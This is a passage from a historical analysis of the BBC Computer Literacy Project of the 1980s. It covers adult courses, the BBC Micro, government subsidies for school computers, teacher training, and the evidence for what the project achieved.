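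Once the series began, the advice service was soon answering more than 2,000 letters a week. By November 1982 it had received 120,000 enquiries, but only a little over 8,000, about one in fifteen, were solely about local clubs and courses. Blyth does not break down the rest. The service also answered questions about the programmes, the software and the BBC Micro. Many of the enquiries were probably about the machine, since Acorn had a backlog of more than 20,000 orders in April. The large total is therefore weak evidence that viewers were going on to take courses.

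The reply Joan receives refers her to an evening class at a further education college. The BBC reports that every such college recorded the series, so her tutor could show the organ and the robot arm again. In 1983, London's adult education guide *Floodlight* added the words "BBC linked" to the heading for its beginners' courses.

In the spring of 1982 a college was also the surest place to find a computer. Acorn had begun taking orders for the BBC Micro in December 1981, but the chip that controlled the display failed when it warmed up. The company made only 1,000 machines in January, 2,500 in February and 5,000 in March. Hardly anybody could therefore follow the examples in the first broadcasts at home on the computer the BBC had commissioned for the purpose.

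### 30 Hour BASIC

*30 Hour BASIC* was a National Extension College course written by Clive Prigmore of Orpington College of Further Education. In June 1981 the BBC announced three ways to take it. Students could study by post with the National Extension College, combine work at home with sessions at a supporting college, or buy the book and teach themselves. The second option, known as flexi-study, let students without a computer use one at the college.

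The course was practical. Students learnt to sort files and records, print letters and addresses, and invent their own games, according to the Centre for Computing History's catalogue entry for *30 Hour BASIC Electron Edition*. Prigmore did not treat knowing the language as enough, and also taught them how to structure a program. Richard Freeman, who directed the National Extension College, told Blyth that the students had no experience of computers, so the course was "as non-threatening as possible".

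The course appeared for rival makes as well as for the Electron, Acorn's cheaper home computer. The Centre for Computing History's *30 Hour Basic* entry describes a version for Sinclair's ZX81, and Paul Shreeve adapted Prigmore's (1981) *30 Hour BASIC* for the Commodore 64. Both covers carried the name of the television series. Although the broadcasts used one dialect of BASIC, publishers could bring out the book in several, which went some way to meet Sinclair's complaint that viewers would be tied to the BBC's computer.

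It is hard to say how many people took the course, because the sources count different things.

| Stage | Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral service | 120,000 by November 1982 | Blyth | Enquiries |
| Referral service | Over 300,000 by mid-1983 | BBC | Enquiries by post and telephone |
| *The Computer Book* | 80,000 | BBC | Copies sold by 1983 |
| *30 Hour BASIC* | 714 in 1981, 2,740 in 1982, 1,500 in 1983 | Blyth | Students registered directly with the National Extension College |
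| *30 Hour BASIC* | 100,000 in the first nine months of 1982; 120,000 by summer 1983 | Blyth | Copies of the book sold |
| *30 Hour BASIC* | 150,000 to 250,000 | Blyth | Copies sold over the whole period |
| *30 Hour BASIC* | Over 150,000, or 160,000 | BBC | People who "signed up" for or took the course |

Most of the 150,000 or 160,000 people in the BBC's two figures were almost certainly buyers of the book rather than enrolled students, and some of them will have got no further than the first chapter. Direct registrations over the three years total 4,954. More than 200 other colleges ran classes based on the course, but Blyth puts their students in the thousands.

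This makes the drop-out rate of 2.6 per cent puzzling. The BBC credits the National Extension College with reporting a very low rate but does not explain how it was calculated, and Blyth gives no rate. Nobody could have known how many book buyers gave up. The figure may cover only students registered directly with the college, in which case about 130 people dropped out. It may also count only formal withdrawals, which would leave out students who stopped sending in work. Freeman remembered employers asking, for the first time, to enrol groups of staff under one tutor, and people who study with colleagues at work are less likely to drop out. The figure does not show that 97 per cent of 160,000 people finished a programming course.

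The direct enrolments were still remarkable for the National Extension College. Its earlier programming course, which it offered from 1972 to 1981, had never had more than seven students.

### Programs sent by television

By 1983 Joan has saved up for a BBC Micro. It comes with a cassette of programs called *Welcome*, which Allen commissioned to show off the computer's colour, sound and graphics. For more software she can buy cassettes, type in listings or, if she also buys a special receiver, download programs from the television signal.

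This last method was telesoftware. Broadcasters sent teletext pages in a continuous cycle, using parts of the television signal that did not appear as picture. When a viewer chose a page number, the television set waited for that page to come round. For telesoftware, the BBC put a computer program on some of these pages. The receiver, a separate box that the BBC expected to cost about £115, picked out those pages and loaded the program straight into the computer's memory. Everybody with the equipment could receive the same program on the same day, with no tape to copy or post.

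The BBC advertised telesoftware in June 1981, but according to its timeline the service started after the first series. The live special of October 1983 introduced viewers to downloading. A cheaper method appeared in March 1983. Home computers stored programs on cassettes as sound, so before the last programme of the second series the BBC asked owners of its machine to have a tape recorder and microphone ready for an end-of-series message.

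Probably few home users had the teletext receiver in the early years. One respondent to Blyth's 2012 survey remembered downloading programs from teletext, but at school rather than at home. The BBC later used the same technique commercially, selling data space to betting shops and a bank.

### How information came back

The BBC's education officers connected the broadcasters to the classrooms. Led by Salkeld, who was based in Leeds, they persuaded colleges, local authorities, teachers and club organisers to use the programmes, and reported back on what those people were teaching and how. "We needed them as much as they needed us," Innes said of the people in adult education, because the BBC's plans would fail if colleges ignored them.

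The referral service came out of these conversations. The officers found plenty of enthusiasm for the project among their contacts but nobody to coordinate it, so the BBC created a central point for information. Broadcasting Support Services could then tell from its register which areas had classes and clubs, and from its enquiries what viewers wanted to know.

Audience research also gave the programme makers feedback. In the summary of her 2018 interview with the BBC, Innes recalled that viewers across the social spectrum appreciated the programmes more the more technical they were. Radcliffe remembered research into styles ranging from didactic to merely intriguing before the team settled on a general audience. These memories are decades old. The next series was more technical, but it is difficult to trace a particular change in the programmes to a particular finding.

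### From first lessons to a weekly magazine

Allen took over from Kriwaczek as producer for the BBC's *Making the Most of the Micro* (1983). McNaught-Davis stayed, but specialists such as John Coll and the programmer Ian Trackman replaced Serle, who had played the beginner. Most of the ten programmes covered a single use of a personal computer, such as drawing pictures, keeping records, making sounds or controlling a motor.

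The second programme, on BASIC, opened with the cricket photographer Patrick Eagar, who had taught himself the language on a Sinclair ZX81 and then an Apple, and used his own programs to manage his business. McNaught-Davis compared a program to an order for a Chinese meal and introduced three structures: the sequence, the loop and the branch, where a program chooses between two courses of action. He then spent more than ten minutes building an arithmetic test program, while a class of children took the same kind of test at their school, and improved it with ideas from one of their teachers. Viewers had simply watched the robot arm a year earlier, but an owner of almost any home computer could have written this program the next day, after adjusting it for that computer's dialect of BASIC.

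The new approach suited Joan after a year of evening classes. It offered less to someone at the level where she had started, although the BBC had repeated *The Computer Programme* on Sunday mornings that autumn and the book was still on sale.

The response to the two series led the BBC to broadcast a two-hour live special for viewers' feedback on BBC 1 one Sunday morning in October 1983. The presenters also demonstrated electronic mail. Innes wrote an internal memo that year asking for more money for what became *Micro Live*. A second special followed in June 1984.

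*Micro Live* ran weekly from October 1984 until 1987, with McNaught-Davis, Lesley Judd, Fred Harris and an American reporter called Freff. Its half-hour programmes covered news, research and new products, and viewers could watch them in any order. Short series on particular subjects, such as robotics in *Computers in Control* and office technology in *The Electronic Office*, kept some of the earlier structure. Two programmes, *The Chip Shop* and *Inside Information*, ran on radio. In October 1984 the BBC was also planning a version of *Micro Live* for local stations, but staff changes and budget cuts stopped it.

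The magazine format let the BBC keep up with a fast-changing subject in a way a ten-part course could not. But a beginner who switched on halfway through 1986 would have found the week's news instead of the first lesson Joan had found, and no obvious class to join afterwards. Radcliffe remembered public interest falling away within a few years of the first specials, and Innes recalled that the channel controllers wanted to move on.

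## How did computers and teacher training reach schools?

Although the BBC planned its project for adults at home, education accounted for a quarter of BBC Micro sales by October 1983, according to Blyth, and many people who grew up in the 1980s remember the machine from school. Two government schemes supported its use there. The Department of Industry, which became the Department of Trade and Industry in 1983, paid half the price of a computer for nearly every school. The Department of Education and Science paid for teacher training and classroom software through the Microelectronics Education Programme. The BBC ran neither scheme, but it had commissioned a machine that qualified for the subsidy and made programmes that teachers could use in lessons.

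### Half the price of one computer

Margaret Thatcher announced the subsidy on 6 April 1981. Kenneth Baker told MPs the same day that the aim was a microcomputer in every secondary school by the end of 1982 (Hansard, 1981). He estimated that about half of these schools had none when the scheme opened on 1 June (Hansard, 1981). To qualify, a school had to lack a microcomputer and have two teachers who had taken basic training or could be available for it (Hansard, 1981).

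A school chose a package built around either the BBC Micro or the 380Z from Research Machines of Oxford, and received a voucher for half the cost. Baker said in Hansard (1981) that he had no evidence of supply difficulties and that the BBC Micro should be available from about September. Production problems at Acorn lasted into 1982, so schools that chose the BBC Micro must have waited.

The department then made the same offer to primary schools and helped secondary schools to upgrade. The figures below come from ministers' answers in July 1984 (Hansard, 1984) and November 1984 (Hansard, 1984), and from the final count in Hansard (1985).

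| Scheme | Dates | What a school could buy at half price | Uptake | Cost to the department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary schools | June 1981 to December 1982 | BBC Micro or Research Machines 380Z | 6,511 schools | £3.4 million |
| Primary schools | October 1982 to December 1984 | BBC Micro, Research Machines 480Z or Sinclair Spectrum | 27,407 schools | £8.4 million by November 1984 |
| Secondary extension | Ended June 1984 | An upgrade of the first computer and extra equipment | Over 4,000 applications | £1.6 million by November 1984 |

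More than 95 per cent of eligible schools took part, but the subsidy covered only one computer in each. Schools and local authorities bought the rest, sometimes with money from parents. By July 1984 secondary schools had an average of seven computers.

The subsidy probably influenced which computers schools bought more than how many. John Butcher, a junior minister, said in Hansard (1984) that the department had chosen the approved machines on technical, educational and financial grounds. All were British, though schools could buy foreign machines at full price. David Dodds, a junior school teacher who said he admired the Spectrum, complained in a Sinclair magazine that the discount had made the BBC Micro look "too good to miss". He added that schools had not benefited when Sinclair cut the Spectrum's price.

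The educational purpose was less clear. In *Microworlds and Real Worlds*, a lecture to a European conference, Barry MacDonald (1992) argued that the industry department had given schools equipment without any particular educational aim. He suspected that government support for school computing was partly a hidden subsidy to the computer industry. Baker's answer of 6 April 1981 fits this reading, because it replied to a question about how to make schools more aware of industry's needs.

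### Did 85 per cent of primary schools choose the BBC Micro?

According to the BBC archive, over 85 per cent of primary schools and 65 per cent of secondary schools opted for BBC Micros under the government's scheme. Ministers gave Parliament the uptake by type of school but not by make of computer. In January 1984 an MP asked Butcher to list the types of computer bought over the previous three years. Butcher named the approved models but gave no quantities.

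The *Acorn Advert* site provides a partial check. It lists 422 applications made by November 1982, of which 322 (76 per cent) were for the BBC Micro, 97 for a Research Machines computer and three for the Sinclair Spectrum. The site assigns these figures to the secondary scheme, which is almost certainly a mistake. Secondary schools could not choose a Spectrum, and about 300 of them had applied in the scheme's first few weeks. The applications more likely came from the first primary schools to apply, since their scheme had opened in October.

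An eventual share of 85 per cent in primary schools is therefore believable, but the archive lists it among results achieved by 1983, when thousands of primary schools had yet to apply. The 65 per cent figure for secondary schools has no independent support, though it is plausible because many local authorities had already adopted the 380Z as their standard.

Blyth found higher figures in the sellers' documents. A 1985 BBC paper put adoption of the more expensive BBC Micro at 80 per cent of schools, and 1986 marketing for a later model claimed 82 per cent of primary schools and 92 per cent of secondary schools. These figures probably count every school that owned at least one BBC machine, including schools that had spent their subsidy on something else. All the figures measure ownership rather than how much pupils used the machines.

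### What the Microelectronics Education Programme did

The education department announced the Microelectronics Education Programme in March 1980. According to Hansard (1980), it would have £9 million over four years and cover England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Ministers later extended it to March 1986. The BBC's archive credits Baker with setting up the programme, but he did not join Thatcher's government until January 1981. Blyth credits the industry department.

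Its director, Richard Fothergill, worked with a small staff from a semi-detached house in the north of England. They dealt with teachers mainly through 14 regional centres, usually run by a local education authority, which offered advice and information. Four more centres, in Newcastle, Manchester, Bristol and Ilford, specialised in children with special educational needs.

According to an itemised account in Hansard, the programme spent £2.96 million in 1981–82, with 42 per cent going to curriculum materials and software, 24 per cent to the regional centres and 23 per cent to teacher training. Training had taken a much larger share of a smaller budget the year before. Over the two years it received just under a third of the spending, in line with the government's forecast of up to one third in Hansard (1981).

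The courses for 1982–83 were mostly about uses of the technology. Birmingham's contract, the largest at £110,100, covered four subjects that recurred around the country:

- control technology, or using a computer to operate other equipment;
- communications technology;
- the computer as a device;
- computer-based learning, in which pupils use programs to study other subjects.

Other regions offered electronics, computer studies or office studies. Some teachers had already spent a year on a course at Birmingham University, and head teachers could take a much smaller course at North Cheshire College.

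Teachers also wrote much of the software. The programme paid a Mrs Hewer £487 for work on teaching number and gender in French to eleven- and twelve-year-olds, and a Mr Redhead £2,000 to amend and supply seven physics programs. It gave £500 to J. F. Hewitson of Oundle to convert a biology program for the BBC Micro. Durham released teachers from their classes to write software. Several schools received £100 for an account of how one program, such as *Hunt the Thimble*, had worked in the classroom. The Schools Council received a much larger sum, £291,000 in 1981–82, for its Computers in the Curriculum project. The BBC received about £14,000 over two years for ten educational radio programmes.

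Primary schools that joined the subsidy scheme received a software collection called MicroPrimer. TPEA's *DTI Primary Scheme* records that members of a teachers' group, Micros and Primary Education, had specified most of its programs.

By April 1983 the programme had about 350 pieces of software, but William Shelton, a junior education minister, agreed in Hansard (1983) that there were "far more problems with software" than with supplying machines or training teachers. MacDonald blamed the software problems on haste. The education department had published the programme's strategy on the day that Thatcher announced the computers, and by July, according to Hansard (1981), the programme's staff were preparing training materials for the other department's scheme. They had to set up a national network, train teachers and produce software for every subject at once, while the machines were arriving.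 MacDonald thought the result was quantity without quality control, and quoted another critic, John Self, who called it the "Let a thousand weeds bloom" approach.

Scotland had its own, smaller programme. In Hansard (1980), the Scottish Secretary, George Younger, put its budget at about £1 million over four years, plus £0.3 million of equipment to lend to schools and colleges and a development centre at Paisley College of Technology. Hansard records that in 1983 he decided to continue it indefinitely as a software library, information centre and research facility. It then came under the Scottish Council for Educational Technology, an established body. In England, the government closed the Microelectronics Education Programme in 1986 and set up a new support unit. MacDonald reports that the unit's staff were told to start again and do everything differently. If he is right, Scotland was better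 placed to keep what its staff had learnt.

### Two teachers from each school

Planners could not send every teacher on a course before the computers arrived, so they relied on cascade training. National staff briefed regional co-ordinators, who organised courses with local authorities. Each school sent two teachers, who were supposed to pass on what they had learnt to their colleagues.

In a secondary school with fifty teachers, the two who went on a short course would have had to train the other forty-eight between lessons, with one computer. This could work only if they understood the course well and had enough standing for colleagues to listen to them. Roger Broadie, who had worked for the Microelectronics Education Programme, told Blyth that "some schools took it seriously", while others sent anybody, often very junior staff. He remembered local authorities where nobody knew what a computer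 was, so the job went to the maths or science adviser. Every local authority had to take part, but the teaching they gave was "all over the place".

The official totals still rose quickly. In July 1982 Shelton reported in Hansard (1982) that over 3,000 teachers had attended pilot courses and that another 10,000 would attend shorter ones that year. By February 1985 the government's estimate in Hansard (1985) was 80,000 secondary teachers. Two years later Angela Rumbold, then an education minister, said in Hansard (1987) that well over half of all teachers had attended at least an introductory course since 1980.

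The people who ran the training were less satisfied. Personal Computer News' *Low Marks On Schools Micros* reported that in about the summer of 1984 Anita Straker of the Microelectronics Education Programme told a teachers' summer school that three in four teachers were not adequately trained to use micros in class. She and the ministers may have been counting different things. A teacher who had spent a day learning to load a program from a cassette would count as trained in a parliamentary answer, but might still avoid using the computer in a lesson. MacDonald concluded that the cascade had failed.

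### What happened in classrooms

The government did not commission an independent evaluation of its schemes. Butcher told MPs that his department had not assessed how well the subsidised computers performed afterwards. MacDonald had led the evaluation of an earlier national programme in the 1970s. He and the civil servants had quarrelled constantly, and the government never published his report. He believed that this experience was one reason why ministers avoided outside scrutiny in the 1980s. He was not a neutral witness, and he called his own account "highly contestable". But he quotes a suppressed report by the programme's director, who also thought the work had been "far too rushed". MacDonald adds that the programme suffered because the director, who had a budget of £9 million, needed permission from London to buy anything costing more than £50.

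The available surveys show that pupils could have had little time on a computer. The 1985 survey of English schools found 0.9 microcomputers per 100 pupils in primary schools and 1.7 in secondary schools, according to Hansard (1987). If every computer had been used for 25 hours a week by one child at a time, each secondary pupil would have had about 25 minutes a week and each primary pupil about 14. Children usually shared, which gave them more time at the screen but not at the keyboard. One respondent to Blyth's survey recalled that lucky pupils in 1982 or 1983 got half an hour to an hour a week, while he had perhaps two sessions a year.

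By the official estimates in Hansard, the average secondary school had 13.4 computers in 1984–85 and 41.1 in 1989–90, while the average primary school went from 1.7 to 4.3. Use did not keep pace with supply. In a quick national review for one of the ministries in 1988, MacDonald and colleagues found that some primary teachers had moved beyond drill exercises in the previous two years, but that even the few computers available were "far from being fully utilised". They judged the situation in secondary schools to be considerably worse, although those schools had more computers. Secondary schools had used them mainly for examination courses in computing and business studies, and many teachers of other subjects were only beginning to see a use for them.

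In 1985, more primary than secondary heads had also reported that computers had made a significant contribution to teaching, according to Hansard (1987). A primary teacher has the same class all day and can let children take turns on one machine, while a secondary teacher sees a class for a single lesson and has an examination syllabus to finish.

Neil Selwyn's *Exploring Patterns of Computer Use in Schools* (2003) compiles government survey figures by subject. In 1989, 84 per cent of secondary schools reported significant use in computing lessons, compared with 24 per cent in maths, 19 per cent in English and 11 per cent in history. "Significant" meant only twice a week on average, when most teachers taught at least 25 lessons. Head teachers answered the surveys, and they could not easily know what went on in every classroom and may have overstated use. Selwyn argues that this makes the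 finding of low use more convincing.

### From writing programs to using them

No single decision removed programming from British schools. In the early 1980s, a class with a computer and little software could do little with it except program. By the end of the decade, schools had word processors, databases and spreadsheets, and the inspectors wanted teachers of every subject to use them.

The Department of Education and Science's *Information technology from 5 to 16* (1989), a discussion paper from the school inspectors, gives their reasoning. They expected computers to enrich learning in every subject, and wanted pupils to write and redraft on a word processor, search a database of census returns and use a spreadsheet. A child who found handwriting slow and painful could gain more from redrafting an essay on screen than from programming. The inspectors thought most pupils would find the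 technology easy to use and did not need to study its principles formally as a separate subject, leaving specialist computing to those who were interested. They also wanted schools to make up for pupils' limited experience of the technology, and noted that from the late primary years boys often got more encouragement than girls to take an interest in technical things.

There were also practical reasons for this. A teacher who had taken one introductory course could supervise a class of children typing, but few could help thirty children debug their programs. MacDonald adds an economic reason. In the 1970s governments had expected to need a large, highly skilled workforce for the computer age. By 1992 it looked more likely that computers would make some jobs less skilled and eliminate others, which weakened the case for teaching everyone how computers worked.

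The inspectors' plan went beyond office software to include controlling devices, exploring simulations, judging whether information was reliable and discussing the misuse of personal data. Pupils' use of computers at school was narrower. In a survey of secondary pupils that Selwyn reproduces, 45 per cent did word processing at school at least weekly and 24 per cent used spreadsheets. The survey did not list programming. The closest activity it listed was making web pages, which 74 per cent of pupils never did at school.

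The spreadsheet is the common office program closest to BASIC, because a pupil who writes a formula to add up a column has written a very small program and can check the result by hand. Pupils lose that benefit if they only learn which menus to open, and the menus may have changed by the time they start work.

### The return of computing

By 2011 several groups wanted schools to teach programming again. Teachers had formed a network, Computing At School. Ian Livingstone and Alex Hope, in a review for the innovation foundation Nesta of skills for the video games and visual effects industries, called for computer science in the national curriculum. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google, made the criticism that attracted most attention. In his MacTaggart Lecture at the Edinburgh television festival in August 2011, which Blyth quotes, he said Britain was throwing away its computing heritage,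 because its IT curriculum taught pupils to use software but "gives no insight into how it's made".

Schmidt and the games companies stood to benefit from a larger supply of programmers. They could point out that the number of undergraduates studying computer science had fallen by 23.3 per cent over the previous decade, though the collapse of many internet companies after 2000 may also have put students off. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, made a stronger argument that did not depend on the labour market. In *Shut down or restart?* (2012), it said young people should become "creators of technology" as well as consumers of it. It recommended replacing the label ICT, for information and communication technology, with three clearer terms: digital literacy for the everyday ability to use computers, information technology for their application to practical purposes, and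 computer science for the principles by which they work. Under the single label, a school could teach only digital literacy and believe it had covered all three.

The government accepted much of this. According to text reproduced by TPEA, the government considered the existing ICT curriculum "dull and demotivating" and said fewer pupils were going on to further study. Michael Gove, the education secretary, withdrew the prescribed content from September 2012, leaving schools to decide what to teach until a replacement was ready.

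Computing became a new subject in England's national curriculum in September 2014. Children start it at five. By seven they are supposed to know what an algorithm is, write and correct simple programs, and predict what a program will do before running it. The BBC joined the revival of computing teaching in 2016 with the micro:bit, a small programmable circuit board for pupils. By 2026 ministers were planning further changes to the curriculum.

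## What did the project achieve, and for whom?

Schools became a large market for the BBC Micro, but the BBC had set out to reach adults at home. There is fairly good evidence of how many of them watched the programmes, but much less evidence of what they learnt. The main study of the long-term effects drew mostly on people who already liked computers.

### How many people watched

According to Blyth, individual programmes drew between 500,000 and 1.2 million viewers late at night on BBC 1, and about 250,000 at each of the Sunday-morning and Monday-afternoon showings. The BBC archive gives a higher figure, up to 2 million per programme, and Allen gave about the same figure for 1982 in a lecture summarised by the BBC.

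The figures probably measure different things. The BBC showed every programme of the first series in all three slots, so one that did well late at night could reach about 1.7 million viewers across the three. If so, 1.2 million was the largest audience for a single showing, and 2 million is a rounded-up total for a programme and its repeats. That total would count some people twice.

Estimates of the project's reach, the share of adults who saw at least one programme, are closer together. Blyth gives 16 per cent and the archive 18 per cent. Britain had about 43 million adults, so these are roughly 7 million and nearly 8 million people. In his 2018 interview for the BBC, Radcliffe remembered up to 8 million, which is the archive's percentage expressed as a number of people. Blyth's notes lead to an article Radcliffe wrote in 2008 and to the BBC's 1983 booklet, which he co-edited. The number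 therefore probably comes from audience research done at the time, but every version of it comes through Radcliffe.

The series reached seven million people, a large audience for educational television even when viewers had only three channels. Reach is a generous measure, though, because it counts someone who watched one programme the same as someone who watched all ten. The audience also seems to have been broader than the BBC expected. Its research had assumed viewers would be men in their thirties and forties, but Allen remembered the result as "quite different".

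### How many computers Acorn sold

Before the launch, the BBC expected to sell 12,000 computers, according to Blyth, or 10,000, as Innes recalled for the BBC. Steve Furber of Acorn first suspected these figures were far too low in 1982, when he and two colleagues went to give a seminar at the Institution of Electrical Engineers in London. Three times as many people turned up as the lecture theatre could hold, some by coach from Birmingham, and the speakers had to come back twice.

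Acorn could not make the machines fast enough because the display chip, supplied by the British electronics firm Ferranti, failed when it warmed up. "We were either delivering or going bust," Andy Hopper, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked with Acorn, told Blyth. Early samples, which had ceramic cases, had passed when Acorn tested them by heating them in Hopper's Aga cooker. The production chips had plastic cases, and the picture blurred and then vanished. That run contained 35,000 chips, and Radcliffe remembered a failure rate of 95 per cent among the early ones.

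The April backlog of over 20,000 orders was more than twice Acorn's output in the first three months of the year. BBC Enterprises, the corporation's commercial arm, had to deal with the complaints. The price of each model also went up by £64, to £299 and £399 according to the BBC timeline.

Acorn passed the original forecast by May all the same. Neither its own sales records nor its distributors' have survived, but Blyth found these counts in the BBC's papers and in an interview with Radcliffe:

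| Date | BBC Micros | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 1982 | 13,385 sold | BBC paper on relations with Acorn |
| 3 October 1983 | 160,000 sold in the UK | BBC technical study group |
| 28 November 1983 | 200,000 despatched | Memo by Radcliffe |
| 1984 | 250,000 sold | Radcliffe's memory in 2007 |
| January 1986 | 500,000 sold | BBC plans to celebrate the 500,000th sale |

The BBC archive is wrong to include worldwide sales of over 2 million in a list headed "Results by 1983". Radcliffe's memo puts the total in late 1983 at a tenth of that. Exports could not account for the difference, because a BBC paper of 1984 put overseas sales at little more than 3 per cent of British sales. The timeline also lists "half a million machines sold" among the events of 1982, but sales reached that number about four years later.

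Two million could be a total for the machine's whole life, which is how Innes used it. *Micro Men, BBC Four* (2009), The Arts Desk's review of a television drama about Acorn and Sinclair, gives 1.5 million. Both totals are hard to reach from the half a million sold by January 1986. Acorn had sold about 140,000 machines a year over the previous two years, and at that rate it would have reached 1.5 million in 1993 and 2 million in late 1996. The 1.5 million is just possible if it includes the BBC Master and other successors, but 2 million would probably have to include Acorn computers that never carried the BBC's name. Blyth gives 1.5 million as the sales of Sinclair's ZX81, so someone may also have confused the two computers. The safest statement is that Acorn had sold about 500,000 by the beginning of 1986, some forty times the forecast.

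The BBC's study group found in October 1983 that homes accounted for 35 per cent of the computer's sales, businesses for 40 per cent and education for the rest. At that share, about 56,000 of the 160,000 machines went to homes. Even if several people shared each one, only a very small fraction of the 7 million viewers had the BBC's computer at home to practise on.

### What did viewers learn?

The BBC's notice of June 1981 stated the aim of teaching interested adults to program and use a microcomputer. The BBC could have tested whether it met this aim by asking a sample of viewers a year later whether they had written a program, or by giving them a short one and asking what it would do. In his booklet, Radcliffe was more modest about what television alone could do. He thought it might explain a little and "perhaps cause people to feel differently about computers and computing". The BBC could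 have tested that too, by asking the same people the same questions before and after the series.

In the research that survives in Blyth's account and in the BBC's interviews, audience researchers measured how many people watched the programmes and how much they appreciated them, but not what they learned. People can enjoy a clear explanation of a loop and be unable to write one the next day. The BBC also evaluated the project in January 1983. Blyth uses this evaluation to profile the people who used the BBC Micro, but she reports no test of what they could do with it. The enquiries, book sales and enrolments are better evidence than audience figures because they show that the programmes led many people to act, but they don't show that people learned.

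Even a test of skills would not have established how much the BBC contributed. Joan, the imagined bookkeeper in Leeds, could write simple programs by 1983. She had watched the series, but she had also taken a class, bought a computer and worked for an employer who was about to computerise the accounts. To credit the BBC with her progress, researchers would have needed to know what happened to similar people who had not watched. Viewers chose to watch, and they were presumably already more curious about computers than their neighbours. The fairest method would have been to question viewers and non-viewers in late 1981 and again a year later, then compare how much each group had changed.

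The project may have taught many people something, but nobody can say how many people or how much they learned. According to the summary of his 2018 interview, Radcliffe thought that knowledge of the basics of computing was no better despite the mass adoption of the technology. This is one man's impression, but he had more reason than most to say the opposite. The BBC archive's list of the project's legacies mentions a generation of coders, but it begins with the words "It is claimed".

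### A survey of enthusiasts

Blyth's 2012 report for Nesta is the fullest attempt to find lasting effects. She searched the BBC's written archives and interviewed more than twenty people from the BBC, Acorn and the software industry. She also ran an online questionnaire from 5 March to 2 April 2012. She advertised it on Twitter and emailed it to about 150 people, chosen because they worked in digital or creative industries and were likely to have been successful innovators. Of the 372 people who started it, 292 finished.

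One respondent wrote, "I owe my career to the BBC Micro." He had founded companies in Silicon Valley, worked for Apple and Google, and earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence. Nearly 90 per cent of respondents had learnt to program in the 1980s, and 42 per cent had helped to set up the companies they worked for.

Those percentages describe only the people who answered Blyth's questionnaire, and she says that they selected themselves and do not reflect the population. Suppose that 10,000 children had a home computer in 1983 and that 200 of them became software developers. A questionnaire that circulates among developers thirty years later will reach some of the 200, and nearly all of those will remember typing in programs. It will reach few or none of the other 9,800, who may have stopped using their computers after six months. The answers would look the same whether the computers had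 turned those 200 children into developers or they would have become developers anyway.

A comparison within the survey could in principle avoid this problem. Blyth found that 67 per cent of the respondents who had owned a BBC Micro worked for companies that developed software, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. But the higher figure is based on only 106 people, so chance alone could shift it by about nine points in either direction. Families who could afford a BBC Micro may also have had other advantages to pass on. Blyth calls these percentages "tentative at best".

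The survey is more useful for showing how enthusiasts learnt. Most described teaching themselves from magazines and instruction books, or learning from a parent or a friend. Only 5 per cent had taken a computing course, and 31 per cent had been unaware of the Computer Literacy Project in the early 1980s. One man who had set up three companies treasured his BBC Micro but was "more-or-less oblivious" to the rest of the project. Many respondents were children at the time, and Blyth suggests the programmes may have reached them through their parents, but she could not establish that from her questionnaire.

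### Would the boom have happened anyway?

Britain was already taking to home computers when the project began. Haddon (1988), in *The Roots and Early History of the British Home Computer Market*, reports that Britain bought more of them per head than any other country and that by 1983 computer magazines together outsold women's magazines. Haddon places the BBC among the organisations that joined a "bandwagon of public interest". Clive Sinclair did much to start it. His ZX81 was on sale before *The Computer Programme* was broadcast, and it sold three times as many units as the BBC Micro had by January 1986. ITV had also covered computers in 1979 with *The Mighty Micro*, a six-part series by the computer scientist Christopher Evans.

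Blyth's survey lends this explanation some support. About as many respondents had started on a Sinclair machine (19 per cent) as on a BBC one (18 per cent). People also did much the same things with different makes. Of those who had used a BBC Micro, 82 per cent wrote programs on it, and of those who had owned another computer, 88 per cent wrote programs on that. The man who owed his career to the BBC Micro had discovered programming on a Sinclair ZX81.

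Dundee is the clearest local case. The Timex factory there assembled Sinclair's computers, and workers, their families and their friends often got hold of one or became interested in programming. The city later had an unusual number of video games companies, among them DMA Design, which created *Grand Theft Auto*. Abertay University also supported the industry, and none of these developments required the BBC.

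The end of the boom also counts against the idea that BBC television was its main cause. Radcliffe remembered good public interest until "the bottom fell out of the market in 1985". Sales collapsed even though *Micro Live* was on the air every week.

The defence of the project is that people needed to be shown why they should want a computer, and cheap machines alone would not have done that. One of Blyth's respondents thought the BBC Micro "hugely influential" even though few children he knew could use one, because it legitimised computers for families without a professional background. His own parents, though poor, had been willing to buy a ZX81. Another found the BBC's version of BASIC awkward and said his school kept its BBC Micros locked up, yet he too thought the project had made an interest in computing respectable.

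Interviews conducted with computer owners in 1987 and 1988 make this more plausible. Skinner (1992), in *Technology, Consumption and the Future*, found that many people had only a vague idea of what their computer could do when they bought it, and that "finding a use" for it came afterwards. Buying one was a way of taking part in a public event that the press, schools, government and manufacturers had all helped to create. People who buy a product without knowing what it is for must be responding to what others tell them about it, and the BBC was unusually trusted. But Skinner's interviews do not separate the BBC's influence from that of the others.

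Two-Bit History credits the project with much of Britain's interest in microcomputers, and quotes an editor of the American magazine *BYTE* who compared Britain with America in 1983. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the BBC's campaign from that of Sinclair's low prices, because Britain had both. The public network PBS showed *The Computer Programme* in America in 1983, with a course attached. Although people received it well, Acorn's American company sold only 1,418 machines in 1984–85. But Apple was already established in American schools and shops, viewers had far more channels, and the BBC had no network of education officers and colleges to call on there. At most, the American sales show that the programmes could not create a market for the computer without such support.

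The best evidence for a separate effect is the growth in training. Blyth counted the computer courses listed in London's *Floodlight* guide and found 100 in 1978–79, 106 in 1981–82, 241 in 1983–84 and 299 in 1984–85. Courses for complete beginners tripled between 1981–82 and 1983–84. The timing fits, since colleges needed a few months to respond to the programmes and list new classes.

The number of colleges offering introductory computing classes for adults also fits the home computer boom, which Haddon says peaked in 1983, and London may not have been typical. But a college that advertised a "BBC linked" course was telling students why it ran the course. Sinclair's sales alone seem unlikely to have led so many colleges to offer these classes, because someone who had bought a ZX81 to play games didn't particularly need one. Britain would almost certainly have had a home computer boom without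 the BBC, but the project probably led more adults to treat computing as something to learn about, and those who did had classes to attend.

### Who was left out?

The BBC's television audience was broader than the group who bought its computer. Blyth's 1982 profile shows that the main users of the BBC Micro were mostly middle-class men under 45 with some experience of computers. In nine cases out of ten the main user was also the buyer, and only 17 per cent said anybody else used the machine. The project was meant for beginners, and *30 Hour BASIC* reached them better than the computer did.

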